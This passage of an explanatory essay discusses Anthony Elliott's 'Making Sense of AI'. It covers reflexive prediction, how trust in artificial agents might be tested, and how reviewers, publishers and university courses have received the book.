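This would be right if there were only one algorithm and nobody reacted to it. Suppose a city has two roads into the centre and five rival navigation apps. At eight o'clock the main road is jammed, so each app sends its drivers down the side road. By a quarter past, the side road is jammed and the main road is clear, so the apps send everyone back. Each app followed its rules, but its prediction was wrong because it left out what the other four were about to do. A single app could avoid the problem by sending half its drivers each way, but five competitors that keep their advice secret can't coordinate so easily.

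Someone with all five programs and the position of every car might in principle predict the traffic. But if she published her forecast, drivers would read it and change their plans, which would make it wrong. The police forecast in the city of North and South had the opposite effect, causing what it predicted.

Elliott could have made this reply himself. He told Seriously Social that modern societies are "high reflexivity" societies, where people get information about their own behaviour almost immediately and adjust to it. He contrasted this with the slower world of the Spanish flu. More predictions give people more to react to, so an algorithmic world may well be harder to predict than the one it replaced, at least where people can see the predictions and respond to them.

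### Trust in artificial agents

If people can't foresee what such systems will do together, they need another basis for trusting them. Elliott says social scientists must take up "key ethical questions of trust in artificial agents", whose effects can reach far in time and space (p. 196, quoted by Brzeziński). An artificial agent here is a system that acts for someone, as the bank's software does when it refuses a loan. The applicant may live in another city and feel the effects for years. She can't meet the software to judge whether to trust it, and it has no reputation of its own to lose.

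The demand is reasonable, but in the passage Brzeziński quotes, Elliott doesn't say how an artificial agent could earn trust or how to test whether it deserves that trust. These are separate problems, because people often trust things that don't deserve it. For example, more than 4.5 million Australians downloaded COVIDSafe within days of its release, which is decent evidence that they were willing to try the app but doesn't show what the government would do with their data.

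A hospital could start testing an agent by looking at the agent's mistakes. Suppose it is considering software that approves repeat prescriptions, and tries it on 1,000 old ones, including 20 that pharmacists know were dangerous. The software stops 18 of the 20 and approves everything else. Although it is right 99.8% of the time, it lets through a tenth of the dangerous prescriptions.

The hospital would also have to test its staff. It could insert a few known errors into the software's decisions during a drill and count how many the pharmacists catch. If they catch nearly all of them in the first month and hardly any in the sixth, they have come to trust the software more than they should, even if the software hasn't changed. Sociologists are well placed to study this excessive trust, which is perhaps what Elliott has in mind.

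Neither test helps a patient much if she can't see the results. She has to trust the hospital to run both properly and report the results honestly. Trust in an artificial agent therefore usually includes trust in the people who test it and in whoever decides what they may publish.

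## How have reviewers and teachers received the book?

Two academics have reviewed *Making Sense of AI* at length, and both like it. Gubenko raised two objections in the *International Journal of Technoethics* in 2022. Brzeziński reviewed it together with *Algorithmic Intimacy* in the social theory journal *Thesis Eleven* in 2023 and had no substantial criticism.

### A broad view, with gaps

Both reviewers admire the book's breadth. Gubenko credits Elliott with attempting "systems thinking", that is, treating the social, political, economic and environmental sides of AI as connected. For instance, automating a warehouse may also change local incomes, electricity use and how much the company knows about its staff.

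Gubenko says that Elliott spells out some of these connections and leaves many for readers to find, and she thinks this is probably the book's main benefit. She compares him to the psychologist Norman Maier. In a well-known 1931 experiment, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident, and many then solved the problem, usually without realising he had helped.

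The comparison is generous to Elliott. Maier knew the answer and could count how many people found it, but Gubenko has no such count for Elliott's readers. The book is also for beginners, who are most likely to miss a connection that nobody points out.

Her praise for the last chapter is easier to accept. She thinks it may be one of the best parts of the book, because imagining several futures prepares people for uncertainty and helps them notice what they could do about it. She cites psychological research suggesting that people judge more fairly after considering alternatives. The chapter could be a good exercise even if it is little use as a forecast.

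Gubenko first objects that Elliott mentions education and art only briefly and doesn't explain why. She has a professional interest in these topics, having co-written a paper on creativity in humans and robots, but she seems to be right, at least about education. Software that marks school essays would raise most of the book's questions: whether teachers lose work, whether pupils who write in a dialect get lower marks, and who keeps the essays. Many student readers would also have some experience of it. Elliott couldn't cover everything in 220 pages, but he could have explained why he gave these topics so little space.

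### Moderator or interpreter?

Gubenko's other, more serious objection is that a substantial part of the book "simply paraphrases existing accounts" by essayists, technologists and AI pioneers. Reading it often reminded her of binge-watching TED talks, with Elliott as a "mere moderator". Earlier in the review, she praised the same feature, saying that the many expert voices help readers work out their own understanding of AI. These views are consistent, because hearing many experts helps a beginner much more if someone explains how their claims fit together.

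Suppose one economist says that automation threatens half of all jobs, and another says a tenth. A moderator would just report both figures, but a good teacher would find out how each economist counted. The first included every job in which machines could do some important task, while the second included only jobs in which machines could do nearly everything. The two economists may not disagree, but a student who has only the figures can't tell.

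Elliott says on the first page that he doesn't aim to present the current state of AI, and Gubenko infers that he chose the moderator's role deliberately. He may have, but that doesn't answer her objection. His stated aim justifies leaving out the latest systems, which would soon have been out of date anyway, but not declining to judge what other people say about AI. If anything, readers can expect more judgement from an author who has decided not to report on the technology.

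A better defence is that the book is an introduction. A student who has never heard of Foucault or Zuboff needs a short, fair account of their ideas before any criticism, and few people expect original research in a first book on a subject. "Mere moderator" is also too harsh a description of Elliott when he criticises the sceptics or makes his argument about retraining.

Even so, paraphrase with too little judgement can mislead. Elliott groups Nicholas Carr with the sceptics, for instance, which could give a student the wrong idea of Carr. Elliott also paraphrases technologists, whose talks students can watch for free. Students would presumably buy this book for a sociologist's assessment of those talks, which is harder to find. Gubenko still concludes that Elliott condenses the many meanings of AI intelligently and makes readers want to explore the subject further.

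Brzeziński sees much the same approach as a virtue. He calls Elliott an "interpreter", a term from *Legislators and Interpreters* (1987) by the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. Bauman's interpreter is an intellectual who helps people make sense of a complicated and ambiguous world and prepares the ground for a discussion of what should change, while his legislator designs a perfectly ordered world and works with people in power to create it. Bauman thought intellectuals were moving from legislating to interpreting as modernity gave way to postmodernity. Brzeziński thinks AI has made interpreters indispensable again, and that Elliott is one of the most distinguished.

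An interpreter has to understand each speaker well enough to explain them to the others, while a moderator only has to give everyone a turn. The two reviewers therefore differ partly about how well Elliott explains the experts to one another. Brzeziński's main evidence is that description and criticism are "neatly balanced" in the book. This suggests that Elliott is fair, but he could be fair to every expert without showing how their views fit together.

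Bauman's distinction also helps Elliott justify calling for dialogue about inequality without proposing much himself, since an interpreter isn't supposed to draw up plans for society. But a writer can recommend specific changes, such as requiring a police force to publish its patrol records, without designing a perfect world.

Brzeziński ends with an analogy that Bauman borrowed from the psychologist Gustav Ichheiser. A room has three doors, and beside each door is a switch that turns on a light of a different colour, so three people who enter by different doors will disagree about the colour of the walls. Bauman said he tried to combine their experiences by entering the same room through a different door each time, and Brzeziński thinks Elliott does this in his books on AI. This praise suits the series better than any one book, because someone who reads only *Making Sense of AI* sees the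 subject from only one perspective.

He also likes that Elliott draws on older social theorists, such as Georg Simmel and Jürgen Habermas, while insisting that AI requires new theory. He calls Elliott's own framework "extremely valuable", but he doesn't test it against a rival or identify an argument that fails. His review is therefore more useful for understanding Elliott's aims than for judging how well Elliott achieves them.

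### What the publisher quotes

The endorsements on Polity's flyer for Elliott's books also praise his range. Helga Nowotny calls *Making Sense of AI* "a far-reaching survey" and "a sense-making guide". Sarah Pink, who directs the Emerging Technologies Research Lab at Monash University, calls it "clear and accessible" and welcomes a sociological introduction to a field that engineers and computer scientists too often dominate. Neither credits Elliott with a new theory or finding, so their praise doesn't contradict Gubenko's complaint about paraphrase.

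Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so they are unlikely to be a balanced sample. Nowotny also has some connection to Elliott's work. Paul Trauttmansdorff (2023), reviewing *Algorithmic Intimacy* in *Science & Technology Studies*, notes that Elliott repeatedly refers to her, among other scholars, and Polity published her own *In AI We Trust* in 2021. She knows the subject well and may be right, but her opinion is less independent than Gubenko's.

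On its catalogue page for Elliott's book, the publisher quotes Gubenko calling it "an interesting attempt at building a multidimensional account of AI" and saying that social science students and researchers may find it useful. The publisher leaves out both of her objections. Advertising normally omits criticism, and "an interesting attempt" is fairly mild praise.

A quotation from Brzeziński is more misleading. The Portobello Bookshop's page for Elliott's book includes his remark that Elliott's books on AI form a "comprehensive, multidimensional picture" of the digital revolution. In the review, this remark is part of the comparison with the three doors and describes the books together. The quotation keeps the plural "books", but a shopper could easily take it as a verdict on this one.

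### Reviews of Elliott's other AI books

Reviewers of Elliott's other books on AI also tend to praise his range, and two of them wanted more depth. The Canadian reviewer who described *The Culture of AI* as a book about people recommended it in 2020 to social scientists who knew little or nothing about the technology. The reviewer found some of Elliott's choices of thinkers and topics arbitrary, and thought experienced researchers might get less from the book. The reviewer also observed that Elliott set out debates without rushing to take a side. This sounds much like Gubenko's description of Elliott as a moderator, which came two years later and concerned a different book, although the Canadian reviewer didn't complain of paraphrase.

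Elliott sounds more opinionated in University College Dublin's notice of *The Culture of AI*. The notice summarizes his answer to whether robots will destroy jobs as "most likely yes". He calls robotics "largely collar blind", meaning that it threatens office workers as well as manual ones, and gives the example of a robot that lays 3,000 bricks a day when an average construction worker lays 500. Both accounts could be right, since an author can have firm views about jobs without deciding whether AI is good or bad overall. The notice is more useful as a summary of Elliott's argument than as an assessment of it, because it contains no criticism and the university had recently provided money for him to visit.

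Trauttmansdorff calls *Algorithmic Intimacy* a "very important critical introduction" and finds its explanations of automation and prediction convincing. But he thinks Elliott's sober, diagnostic style sometimes leaves too little room for the cases his argument depends on. He wants to know more about the people who design, monitor and repair the systems, what happens when the products fail, and how users differ. With a therapy chatbot, for example, a reader might ask who notices when it misunderstands someone in distress, and whether a lonely teenager uses it the same way as a busy manager.

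Smithies's complaint about *Algorithms of Anxiety* is instead that it is too negative. He finds the book powerful, including a chapter that uses Freud's ideas about desire and death to interpret the Netflix series *Squid Game*, but he calls the concluding chapter, which catalogues fears, particularly grim. Elliott is clearly more than a moderator in that chapter. Brzeziński, by contrast, found *Algorithmic Intimacy* far from one-sidedly dystopian. The two reviewers may have different tastes, but Elliott chose fear as the subject of the later book, which suggests that his tone has changed too.

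### Use in teaching

There is little public record of anyone teaching with *Making Sense of AI*. The publisher's catalogue lists it as a textbook, but this shows only how the publisher wants to sell it. The German bookseller Schweitzer lists the book's target group as "professional and scholarly". Tenlong, a Taiwanese bookseller, files it under algorithms and data structures, which might mislead programming students.

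Tenlong also advertises a simplified Chinese translation but doesn't give its translator, publisher or date. This is some evidence that a Chinese edition exists, but not that anyone teaches from it.

Three university courses on almost exactly the book's subject don't list it. Lund University's *Literature for SIMS40, AI in Society* (2025) lists about 1,850 pages of reading, including nine books, among them Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The University of Edinburgh's *Algorithms, AI and Society*, a third-year undergraduate sociology course for 2026/27, lists five books, including Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and Society*, a master's module for the same year, lists ten articles and reports but no books, so the omission of Elliott's book there doesn't show how it compares with others.

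Three courses are far too few to show that teachers have rejected the book, and many reading lists aren't public. For example, Shah's *Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 15-week course on subjects including surveillance, work and inequality. The American Sociological Association publishes the course's goals and assignments openly, but only subscribers can see the full syllabus.

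The Edinburgh course suggests one reason a teacher might choose something else. Each of its ten two-hour sessions includes a lecture, which can already provide the kind of overview that Elliott offers. Students are also expected to judge how far the evidence supports or undermines sociological theories, and for that they need detailed cases more than summaries of a debate. Elliott's book would probably be more useful in the first week of a course, before students know who the main writers are. A teacher could assign chapter 2 with a chapter by Carr and ask the class whether Carr really belongs among the sceptics.
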